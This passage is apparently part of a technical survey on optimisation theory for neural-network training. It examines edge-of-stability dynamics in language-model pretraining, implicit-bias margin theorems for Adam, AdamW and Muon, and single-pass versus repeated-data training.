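Often several directions reach the limit together, and their swings interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore modelled only the average path, which they call a central flow. For one unstable direction, the derivation is short. They write the weights as a moving average plus a swing along u and average the gradient over many swings. The term that changes sign cancels, which leaves ∇L + ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. In observed runs the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the downward push must exactly balance the upward drift. Only one value does this, σ² = 2α/β, which is the square of the turning point in the cycle above. The average path then follows

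$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

The second term penalizes sharpness, with a strength that adjusts automatically. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

The step size η determines both how fast the weights move and which weights training can reach, since doubling η halves the maximum permitted sharpness. Gradient flow captures only the effect on speed.

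In experiments on several architectures, the central flow stayed close to the real weights over long stretches, while gradient flow drifted away once the run reached the edge of stability. But the derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. The approximation is less accurate when steps are very large, and errors from loss spikes and higher-order terms are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

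### What the edge changes

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) mapped where gradient flow stops describing training. They trained the same small image classifier from the same starting weights with ten optimisers, none of which rescales coordinates as Adam does, over a wide range of learning rates. They corrected for momentum, which effectively enlarges the steps. At low rates, the corrected loss and sharpness curves almost coincided, as they should if every optimiser follows gradient flow. At high rates, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate, with a constant that depended on the optimiser. So a gradient-flow theorem can cover many optimisers when the steps are small. But the lowest rates barely reduced the loss in 200,000 steps, which makes them impractical for training.

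The edge also affects which examples a network fits first. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run into two copies and halved the step size in one, which doubled its limit and took it off the edge. After the same total movement (step size times number of steps), the copy still at the edge had made more progress on artificially exaggerated images and on mislabelled ones, and less on typical and borderline images. With cross-entropy instead of squared error, it made more progress only on the mislabelled images. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may be slight in a language model, which has a large vocabulary.

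Training that reaches the edge of stability therefore selects a different solution from the one a gradient-flow theorem predicts. Whether lower sharpness also makes a model better is a separate question, covered below in the comparison of models with equal loss.

### Testing language models for the edge

Two features of language-model training complicate the test. One is AdamW's rescaling of each coordinate. The relevant curvature is that of the loss after the same rescaling, and momentum raises the limit. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive

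$$\text{limit} = \left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\lambda\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where λ and β₁ are again the weight-decay and momentum coefficients. For the Open-1B run, this gives about 84,000 at the peak learning rate and ten times as much after the decay. Weight decay makes almost no difference, because it subtracts 0.1 from about 4,444.

The other complication is that every batch has its own curvature. Suppose η is 0.1 and the curvature in some direction is 10 on half of the batches and 26 on the rest. The average is 18, which is below 2/η = 20. But each step multiplies x by either 0 or −1.6, so x² grows on average by a factor of 1.28 per step. Comparing the average sharpness with 2/η would miss this instability.

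Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, avoided the problem by simulating the instability directly. They tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they did the following:

1. They replaced the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation at the checkpoint and froze AdamW's rescaling.
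2. They added a penalty just strong enough to cancel the most negative curvature, for a reason explained below.
3. They ran the optimiser on this substitute loss for 25 or 50 steps at a range of learning rates around the real one, with the same sequence of batches each time.
4. They recorded the lowest rate at which the weights moved more than 100,000 units away, in the rescaled coordinates. If this critical rate was within 10 per cent of the real learning rate, they counted the checkpoint as being at the edge.

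Training was often at the edge of stability, but not always. In one experiment, researchers trained models of 104, 344 and 787 million parameters at eight peak learning rates and tested ten checkpoints from the constant-rate phase of each run. At the three lowest peak rates, from about 0.0003 to 0.00125, 54 of the 90 checkpoints were at the edge. At peak rates of 0.01 and above, only 12 of 90 were, mostly because training had gone past it. At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical learning rate averaged about a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was worse.

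Going somewhat above the estimated critical learning rate need not hurt. The 787-million-parameter model did best with a peak learning rate of 0.0025, even though its learning rate then exceeded the critical one by more than 10 per cent at four or more of the ten checkpoints.

The effect depended on batch size. This was tested on the 43-million-parameter model, with the learning rate and weight decay adjusted with the square root of the batch size. With batches of about 524,000 or a million tokens, training stayed near the edge for most of the run. With 262,000 tokens, it was near the edge only at the first few checkpoints, and later no rate in the tested range made the simulation explode. The batch size at which the edge appeared varied across five datasets and correlated at 0.95 with the critical batch size, defined here as the largest batch that still gives nearly the best final loss.

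Lowering the learning rate can also move a run off the edge. In the same small model, cutting a peak rate of 0.002 in a single drop to 60, 45 or 30 per cent of its value left none of the later checkpoints at the edge. After a cut to 70 per cent, the outcome depended on the peak rate. Training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 later checkpoints when the peak was 0.008, at 7 when it was 0.004 and at none when it was 0.0005. The sharpness can climb to the new, higher limit only if the reduced rate is large enough for it to get there before the run ends.

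The large production runs described earlier use much bigger batches, which makes the edge more likely, but their learning rate ends much lower, so they may spend much of training at the edge and finish below it. The last stretch would then satisfy the small-step assumption, but it would start from weights that gradient flow would not have reached.

### Curvature that never turns positive

The penalty in the simulation deals with directions in which the loss curves downwards. S is negative in those directions, so the factor 1 − ηS is greater than 1 at every step size. Smaller steps therefore slow the escape but don't prevent it. With S = −2, the displacement grows by a factor of 1.2 per step when the step size is 0.1, and by a factor of 1.02 when it is 0.01.

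Cai, Huang and colleagues found directions of negative curvature throughout pretraining. At 79 of the 90 checkpoints with low learning rates, the most negative curvature was real but less than a tenth as strong as the most positive. They call this the edge of convexity. Under a quadratic approximation of the loss, training would diverge along these directions, but the real run stays stable because the true loss stops matching the approximation. Estimating the most negative curvature from a single batch exaggerates it, because each batch has its own direction of most negative curvature. They therefore drew a fresh batch at every step of the estimate. Without the compensating penalty, the simulation showed no sharp transition at any learning rate.

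Negative curvature weakened as the learning rate fell, from about 850 to between 56 and 540 in runs with a linear decay. It did not vanish, so these models were not at a local minimum. Some theories explain which minimum training selects by approximating the loss around it as a bowl. Those theories therefore don't describe these checkpoints, and taking smaller steps would not fix that. Logistic regression has no directions of negative curvature because its loss is convex.

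### Larger models and Muon

Estimating the Hessian takes a lot of computation, so Kalra and colleagues use a test that takes less. They try multiples of the optimiser's next update and find the smallest learning rate at which the loss goes up, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Dividing 2 by that rate gives the critical sharpness, a measure of curvature along the direction of the update. It is usually lower than the full sharpness because an update also moves along flatter directions.

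In a model with about 100 million parameters, trained with AdamW on batches of about a million tokens, the full sharpness rose to the limit and stayed there while the learning rate was constant, then rose again when the rate fell. The critical sharpness followed the same pattern slightly below the limit.

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It dropped early in training, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and through the next training stage. This is progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but it does not show that the run was at the edge of stability, because the test used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones, which shifts the limit, and they had to rebuild AdamW's running averages, which the checkpoints did not include.

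Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied Muon, mostly without its usual momentum, in models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. For gradient descent on a one-dimensional parabola, three things happen together at step size η = 2/S: a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses it, and any larger step size would make the oscillations grow. With Muon, these three things no longer happen together.

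At 130 million parameters, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon's way of measuring distance approached 2/η while the learning rate η was constant. The curvature along the actual updates was much lower, but it hovered around its own boundary, where an average step leaves the loss unchanged. Successive updates were nearly at right angles, with median cosines between −0.05 and −0.03, whereas an exact reversal would give −1. Loss on held-out text still fell over the whole run. At 1 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues again found that the average step left the loss nearly unchanged and that successive updates were far from reversing.

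In one of their interventions, they doubled the learning rate partway through training a 130-million-parameter model. The loss rose at first, but after the usual learning-rate decay the model ended with a lower validation loss than the unchanged run. A learning rate can therefore be a good choice even when single steps no longer reduce the loss.

| Study | Optimiser | Largest model measured against a sharpness limit | Evidence from larger models |
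|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, Huang and colleagues | AdamW | 787 million parameters | None |
| Kalra and colleagues | AdamW | About 100 million | Sharpness rises during training at 7 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | Muon, mostly without momentum | 130 million | Average steps leave the loss about unchanged at 1 billion |

### Margin theorems for large steps

In logistic regression, gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction with large steps as well as small ones. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (Wu, Braverman and Lee, 2023) proves this for any constant step size, given separable data and a mild condition on the support vectors. The loss may go up and down at first, but the weights eventually grow without limit along the max-margin direction, while their component at right angles to it converges.

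The logistic loss makes this possible because it flattens out as the scores grow. If no input is longer than 1, the sharpness is at most the total loss. With a step size of 10 the sharpness limit is 0.2, so the current sharpness is below the limit once the total loss is below 0.2. The slope of the logistic loss also never exceeds 1, which limits how far a single example can move the weights in one step. The slope of the exponential loss is unbounded, so a misclassified example can cause a huge step that misclassifies another example even more badly. Wu, Braverman and Lee show that gradient descent can then diverge. Cross-entropy has a bounded slope, like the logistic loss.

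The results of Cai, Zhou and colleagues on near-homogeneous deep networks also cover gradient descent with a large fixed step, provided the loss first falls below a level that depends on the step size. The earlier entry condition also applies, so the theorem still does not describe any state that a pretraining run reaches.

On inseparable data, a large step may never become small enough. For example, if the input (1, 0) now appears three times with label +1 and once with label −1, the total loss has its minimum at w₁ = ln 3, where the curvature is 0.75 and the limit on the step size is about 2.67. With a step size of 3, gradient descent from zero eventually alternates between weights of about 2.22 and 0.40, and the predicted probability of label +1 alternates between 0.90 and 0.60. These two probabilities average to exactly the observed frequency of 0.75, because the gradients over a full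 cycle must cancel. But the mean loss alternates between 0.66 and 0.61 and never reaches its minimum of 0.56.

Longer training does not help here. The minimum is unique and its curvature is fixed, so the swings cannot move the weight to a flatter solution, although they can in a deep network. If the step size is lowered to 2, each step near the minimum halves the remaining error, and the weight settles at ln 3.

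## Check which optimiser the theorem describes

Most of the theorems so far concern gradient descent, while the pretraining runs described earlier use AdamW, Muon or a mixture of update rules. On separable data, a different optimiser usually maximises a different margin and therefore selects a different solution. Pretraining stops long before reaching these limits, but the choice of optimiser still measurably affects the weights.

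### Steepest descent under a norm

To turn a gradient into a step, we have to decide how to measure the size of a step. Steepest descent considers all steps of size at most 1 and takes the one that lowers the linear approximation of the loss the most:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\Delta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le 1}\ \nabla L(w_t)\cdot\Delta$$

Three choices of norm give three algorithms:

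- With the Euclidean norm (called the Frobenius norm for a matrix), the best step points along the gradient. This is gradient descent with the step scaled to a fixed length.
- With the max norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, the allowed steps fill a box and the best one is a corner. Every coordinate moves by the full η, and only the sign of its gradient matters. This is sign descent.
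- With the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a matrix, the best step keeps the singular directions of the gradient and sets every non-zero singular value to 1. If the gradient is G = UΣVᵀ, the step is UVᵀ. This is spectral descent.

For the gradient matrix on the left, the three steps (before multiplication by −η) are quite different:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}0.63&0.32\\0.32&0.63\end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

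On linearly separable data, steepest descent under a norm maximises the margin measured in that norm. Earlier work had shown this for two classes and the exponential loss. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the result to many classes and cross-entropy.

### Two answers from one training point

Gradient descent and sign descent can learn different classifiers from a single training point. Suppose the input is (2, 1) with label +1, and both optimisers start from zero weights. The gradient is always a negative multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1). Sign descent raises both weights by the same amount at every step, so it moves them along (1, 1). On the new input (1, −1.5), the weights (2, 1) give a score of 0.5 and the weights (1, 1) give −0.5, so the two classifiers predict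 opposite labels.

Each direction is a max-margin solution under its own norm:

| Direction | Margin when the Euclidean length is 1 | Margin when the largest weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 |

The optimisers also differ in speed. If both start from (3, 0) with the exponential loss and a step size of 0.01, after 10,000 steps sign descent is within 1 degree of (1, 1), while gradient descent is still 24 degrees from (2, 1). Gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, whereas sign descent's steps stay the same size.

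The direction of spectral descent depends on how we arrange the weights. The spectral norm of a single row is its Euclidean length, so with the two weights in a row, spectral descent moves along (2, 1). If we put the weights and the input on the diagonals of 2 × 2 matrices, it moves along (1, 1).

### What Adam, AdamW and Muon compute

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

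$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The stability constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. Without the averaging or ε, the fraction is g/|g|, the sign of the gradient, so Adam becomes sign descent. AdamW also applies weight decay by subtracting ηλw_t at each step.

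Muon averages the gradient matrix and then approximates UVᵀ:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\mathrm{NS}(M_t)$$

NS stands for the Newton–Schulz iteration, which takes less computation than an exact decomposition. It divides M by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant, then applies the polynomial 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ to the singular values, usually five times. The result is only roughly orthogonal. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, five rounds give about 0.69 and 1.11, whereas spectral descent would give 1 and 1.

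### Adam's stability constant

Theorists first analysed Adam with its stability constant. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied Adam without momentum on homogeneous networks that classify all their training data correctly. As the loss goes to zero, so do the gradients and the average of their squares. The constant then makes up nearly all of the denominator in Adam's update, so the denominator becomes the same for every weight and Adam becomes gradient descent with a larger step. Every limit of the weights' direction is a KKT point of the ordinary Euclidean margin problem.

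AdaGrad, an older method, sums the squared gradients of the whole run instead of averaging recent ones, so its denominators stay unequal. Wang and colleagues proved that its limit solves a reweighted margin problem, and found in experiments that the weighting varied with the starting point.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, set the constant to zero and got a different result: in logistic regression, full-batch Adam reaches the largest possible margin measured by the max norm, as sign descent does. Their theorem requires linearly separable data, β₁ ≤ β₂, no zero entries in the first gradient, and a learning rate that falls to zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite. The learning rate must also meet a technical condition, which ordinary power-law schedules satisfy. Baek, Song and Yun (2025) showed in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable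 Data* that Adam can lose this bias when each step uses one sample instead of the full batch.

Both theorems are correct, so we need to know which limit a run of realistic length would resemble. One example is training on the single point (2, 1) with the exponential loss, zero starting weights, a learning rate of 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁸ and no averaging. After about 6,400 steps, the loss is 10⁻⁸ and the direction of the weights is within 1 degree of (1, 1). ε begins to matter only then, and the direction starts turning towards (2, 1). It is halfway there after about 75 billion steps, when the loss is around 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

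Larger simulations support this. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50 random points in 50 dimensions for a million steps. Adam approached the largest max-norm margin both with and without the constant. Fan and colleagues observed both phases in their experiments, but judged that the second begins only after unrealistically long training. Dropping the constant is strictly a false assumption about Adam as used in practice, but it better describes any run of feasible length.

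We can compare √v̂ with ε for each weight in a real run. A model with 7 billion parameters and a gradient of length 1 has a root-mean-square gradient entry of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, over a thousand times the default ε. With 550 billion parameters and a gradient of length 0.1, the ratio is only about 13. Some weights have much smaller gradients than average, and ε could already matter for those.

Adam also converges faster than gradient descent in these theorems. With a learning rate proportional to t^(−1/2), Zhang and colleagues' bound on the margin shortfall shrinks as t^(−1/4), compared with 1/log t for gradient descent. But the bound applies only once the loss falls below the entry threshold described earlier, which pretraining never reaches.

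### Muon in linear models

Fan and colleagues analysed spectral descent in a setting that resembles a prediction head with frozen inputs. The final version of their paper also covers Muon with exact orthogonalisation, according to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026).

For spectral descent with steps proportional to 1/√t, the bound on the margin shortfall is proportional to (log t + n)/√t. The n term matters little for a small dataset, but with n = 10¹³ training tokens, √t is smaller than n until step 10²⁶. This is an upper bound, so convergence could be faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

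Wu, Mansouri and Zhu then proved that Muon loses this bias under its usual approximations. With a fixed number of Newton–Schulz rounds and a positive stabilising constant, Muon converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction, as gradient descent does. The reason is similar to that for Adam. When the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the normalised matrix has tiny singular values, for which the polynomial is nearly linear, so the update is nearly proportional to the gradient. The remaining errors have a finite sum, so Muon stays within a bounded distance of a gradient-descent run as both go to infinity.

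Five rounds multiply a tiny singular value by 3.4445⁵, about 485. With the default constant of 10⁻⁷, the gradient therefore has to be well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ before this regime begins. Pretraining losses and noisy batches make such small gradients very unlikely, so this theorem describes a later stage than any pretraining run reaches.

Removing the constant does not restore the spectral bias either. On a single example whose input matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, Muon's update stays in the proportion 0.69 to 1.11. Gradient descent would give 2 to 1 and spectral descent 1 to 1, so Muon maximises neither margin. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu can recover the spectral margin with a cubic polynomial by increasing the number of rounds with the logarithm of the step count. By step one million, their schedule uses 69 rounds per update, compared with the usual five.

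### Adam and Muon in deep networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin results beyond linear models. They proved that if the direction of the weights converges under Adam, it converges to the direction of a KKT point of the max-norm margin problem. For Muon, the norm is instead the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. They argue that momentum eventually makes little difference because, when the learning rate falls fast enough, the average gradient lines up with the current one.

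They also cover the common practice of using Muon for matrices and Adam for everything else. If η_M and η_A are the two base learning rates, training maximises a margin that measures the weights by

$$\max\left\{\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_M}\max_k\|W_k\|_{\text{spectral}},\ \ \max_i|u_i|\right\}$$

where the W_k are the matrices and the u_i are the other parameters. With a Muon learning rate ten times Adam's, a matrix of spectral norm 10 counts as much as a single parameter of size 1. The learning rates therefore help to define the margin, so tuning them can change which solution the theorem predicts.

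The table lists what these theorems assume and how pretraining compares. Here L is the order of the homogeneous network.

| Hypothesis | Needed for | Does pretraining meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | All | No, there is one class per vocabulary entry |
| A fixed dataset and its full gradient | All | No |
| A loss with an exponential tail | All | Yes, apart from small auxiliary terms |
| Infinitely small steps | All | No |
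| Output with a continuous gradient in the weights | All | Often, but ReLU and hard routing between experts break it |
| Homogeneous network with L ≥ 1 | All | No |
| Learning rate has an infinite sum but falls faster than t^(1/L − 1) | All | No, typical schedules end at about a tenth of the peak |
| Learning rate never rises | Adam, Muon with Adam | Only after the warm-up |
| Weights eventually stay away from zero | All | Yes |
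| Direction of the weights converges | All | No, matrices keep turning under weight decay |
| The limiting direction classifies every example correctly | All | No |
| β₁ ≤ β₂ | Adam, Muon with Adam | Yes, with usual settings |
| No stability constant | Adam, Muon with Adam | Approximately, for weights with large enough gradients |
| Every gradient entry is non-zero at the start | Adam, Muon with Adam | Mostly, but not for embeddings of unused tokens |
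| Exact orthogonalisation | Muon | No, five polynomial rounds only approximate it |
| No weight decay | All | No, for most matrices |

Some of these gaps may be easy to close. Gronich and Vardi can replace the smoothness condition with a weaker one, which holds in ReLU networks if each neuron eventually stops switching on and off for each example. Their ReLU experiments seem to violate even this, yet the margins were similar to those in the smooth networks. The requirement to classify every example correctly is a more serious obstacle because pretraining never meets it, so the theorem's conclusion does not apply to a pretraining run, whichever optimiser it uses.

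When training does get close to zero loss, the choice of optimiser clearly affects the trained network's margins. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 images until the loss was 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent produced the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum produced the largest max-norm margins, and Muon produced the largest spectral margin. The cosine between the current and final weights was above 0.99 throughout the second half of training.

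### Weight decay replaces the margin with a bound

With weight decay, a different kind of theorem applies. If we add decay to steepest descent, the update becomes

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\Delta_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

The new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and the point −Δ_t/λ. That point has norm 1/λ and minimises the linear approximation of the loss over all points with norm at most 1/λ. This update is a step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a function over a bounded set.

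Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, used this connection to show that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_w L(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i |w_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

At such a point, each weight either has a zero gradient or is at the bound, where a gradient descent step would move it past the bound. For Muon, the corresponding bound is on the spectral norm of each matrix. Qu, Huang and Horvath credit this result to Chen, Li and Liu in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

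These results need neither separable data nor growing weights, because a continuous loss always has a minimum on a closed, bounded set. On the single point (2, 1) with λ = 0.1, sign descent with decay approaches (10, 10), the same direction as without decay. On the earlier data with conflicting labels in the ratio 3:1, it converges to the unpenalised optimum, w₁ = ln 3 or about 1.10, provided the steps shrink. Adding the penalty (0.1/2)w₁² to the total loss would instead lower the weight to about 0.97. With λ = 1, sign descent with decay has a bound of 1, and the weight stops there.

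The conflicting-label example also shows that the theorem may be uninformative. When the optimum lies well inside the bound, the bound has no effect, and the KKT conditions require only a zero gradient. A deep network can have many such points, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the optimiser reaches. In the Open-1B run, the estimated typical weight of 0.047 is far below the bound of 10, so the bound has no effect unless a few weights are much larger than the rest. Comparing the largest absolute weight in a checkpoint with the bound, 1/λ, would test this.

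The spectral bound depends on how the training code scales Muon's updates. With exactly orthogonal updates and λ = 0.1, no singular value can settle above 10. For a square matrix of width 4,096, the rescaling in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would raise the bound to about 115.

The theorems still require full-batch gradients, suitable learning rates and weights that converge. In practice, noisy batches keep many weight matrices rotating. The AdamW result leaves out the stability constant. For pretraining, the constrained problem is therefore a better starting point than the margin problem, but it still does not identify the final weights.

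### Differences that appear in transformers

Optimisers can select different solutions long before any limit, and one test of this uses a symmetry of attention. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices in the same way changes nothing the model computes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations.

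With gradient descent, the two copies stayed the same apart from rounding errors. With Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 per cent in relative Frobenius distance. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its path depends on the choice of coordinates even when the model's outputs do not. A theorem that predicts the result of training from the initial function alone therefore cannot be right for Adam. Rotating the matrices rotates Muon's update in the same way, and the copies trained with it separated only later, by about as much as copies with a tiny random difference.

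Singh also compared nine optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. Each method could fit the measurements almost perfectly. Gradient descent, Muon and two other methods with the same rotation property each reached a relative error below 0.3 at some learning rate, while Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58. The rotation property does not fully explain these results, because sign descent with momentum, which lacks it, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough.

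### Switching from Adam to Muon

If the pretraining optimiser has a lasting effect on the model, switching to another one for fine-tuning might cause trouble. Qu and colleagues tested this by pretraining two models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuning them to similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model with each optimiser on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the best validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss) relative to the model before fine-tuning. Lower is better.

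| Fine-tuning method | After Muon pretraining | After Adam pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all weights are fine-tuned, both models do best with the optimiser used to pretrain them. Switching raises the loss by about 0.03 nats per token after Muon pretraining and 0.01 after Adam pretraining. Each figure is an average over three runs, after a search over learning rates.

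LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices. It reduced the degradation from switching optimisers by 39 per cent for the Muon-pretrained model and 78 per cent for the other. Qu and colleagues suggest that a mismatched optimiser damages what the model has learned, and that restricting the update reduces the damage.

The gap was larger on one task with Llama 2-7B, which Meta pretrained with a variant of Adam. After full fine-tuning on mathematics with Adam, the model solved 61.7 per cent of test problems, compared with 57.4 per cent after full fine-tuning with Muon. With LoRA, both optimisers gave a score of about 59.6 per cent. On commonsense questions there was almost no gap, even with full fine-tuning.

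Muon also caused more forgetting. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, average accuracy on commonsense tests fell from 63.5 per cent to 56.8 with Adam and 55.4 with Muon. These larger experiments are weaker evidence for a mismatch. They include no Muon-pretrained Llama for comparison, so Muon might just be worse at this kind of fine-tuning.

Qu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the two optimisers' implicit biases. Consistent with this, the attention matrices in the Muon-pretrained model had a higher stable rank, meaning that their size was spread over more singular directions. But this can follow directly from Muon's updates, which have nearly equal singular values at every step, without any tendency towards a maximum margin. Their simplified model does not separate these explanations, because it fits a single equation Wx = y, for which Muon and gradient descent from zero both converge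 to W = yxᵀ/‖x‖².

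## Check whether the data are seen once or many times

In the classical theorems, gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step and reuses it indefinitely. A training run can violate one of these assumptions without violating the other. An image classifier that makes 90 passes over its training images in small batches violates only the first, while language-model pretraining usually violates both.

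Plain gradient descent on linearly separable data converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction even with small batches. Baek and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Nacson, Srebro and Soudry that this holds for batches of any size. Seeing each example only once makes a bigger difference than using small batches.

### Why a single pass follows the population loss

The training loss is an average over the examples in a dataset. The population loss F is an average over everything the data source could produce, weighted by probability. In a single pass, each batch is new when training reaches it, so the current weights wₜ do not depend on it. If the examples come in random order, the gradient gₜ on the batch therefore equals the population gradient on average:

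$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid w_t] = \nabla F(w_t)$$

When training sees each example only once, every step is a gradient step on the population loss plus noise that averages to zero. From the second pass on, the steps follow the training loss instead, because the first pass has already fitted the weights to these particular examples.

In the earlier four-sentence example, gradient descent repeats the same four sentences forever, and the predicted probability of A after a new sentence tends to 1. Suppose instead that every training sentence is new and has its own tiny feature, and that A follows three times in four. The weight on each tiny feature is updated once, and the feature never appears again, so only the weight on the shared feature affects the predictions. The average update to that shared weight is zero when the predicted probability is 3/4, so the weight stays near ln 3. With a step size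 of 0.1, the probability typically stays between about 0.71 and 0.79 with one example per step, and between about 0.746 and 0.754 with 100 examples per step.

A single-pass run never fits a fixed set of examples, so training does not select among perfect fits. It can still favour some functions over others with the same loss. Suppose two contexts are equally common. One model's loss is 0.2 nats above the minimum on the first context and at the minimum on the second, and another model's losses are the reverse. Both models have a population loss 0.1 nats above the lowest possible, but their predictions differ.

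### Small batches in one pass and in many

Many researchers have argued that the noise from small batches steers networks towards better solutions. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested in *Beyond Implicit Bias* whether this holds in a single pass over the data. They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-5m (5 million synthetic images), another on ImageNet, and the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2-small on C4, a collection of web text. For comparison, they trained each network with repeated passes over a small subset of its data, about 100 million tokens for GPT-2-small.

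When the data were repeated, large-batch runs improved faster at first but levelled off at a worse test loss than small-batch runs. In a single pass, larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps, though they had also processed more data by then. On CIFAR-5m, larger batches did worse after an equal number of examples. So small batches still saved computation in a single pass, but their noise did not lead to better solutions.

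This could be because small-batch runs head for a different and worse kind of solution, or because they follow the same route with more noise. Vyas and colleagues call the second possibility the "golden path" hypothesis. To test it, they switched a GPT-2-small run from 64 to 512 sequences per batch after 2,880 steps. The loss dropped sharply and then followed nearly the same curve, shifted in time, as a run that had used 512 from the start. Switching from 512 to 64 raised the loss, which then followed the small-batch curve.

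Models with equal loss can still predict different things, so they also compared the predicted probabilities using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, the predictions (0.75, 0.25) and (0.60, 0.40) are 0.15 apart. Shortly after the switch, the distance between the switched model and a large-batch model at the same loss was almost the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different random seeds. Without the switch, the distance was larger.

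Differences between seeds could hide a small systematic difference, so Vyas and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-5m with runs that shared their starting weights, and got the same result. They acknowledge that the hypothesis, at least in its simplest form, fails for the weights themselves, partly because networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. They also note that the "single pass" over ImageNet was really ten passes with random changes to the images, and that weight decay still lowered the test loss in single-pass training on CIFAR-5m, so fresh data do not make all regularisation redundant.

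The hypothesis also cannot hold for every loss function. Take the valley ½cx² from the section on step sizes, where x and c are both weights, and let each example add a term ξx, with ξ equally likely to be 1 or −1. These terms average to zero in the population loss. If gradient descent on the population loss starts at x = 0 and c = 10, it never moves. With one fresh example per step and a step size of 0.1, the noise keeps moving x off the valley floor, and each time the gradient lowers c. After 10,000 steps, c is down to about 4.4. With 100 examples per step, it is still about 9.95. Every point on the floor has the same population loss, so the noise selects a flatter solution here.

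Something similar may happen with Adam. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) predict in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* that the batch size and Adam's two averaging coefficients jointly affect sharpness. Their single-epoch pretraining experiments agree qualitatively with this prediction.

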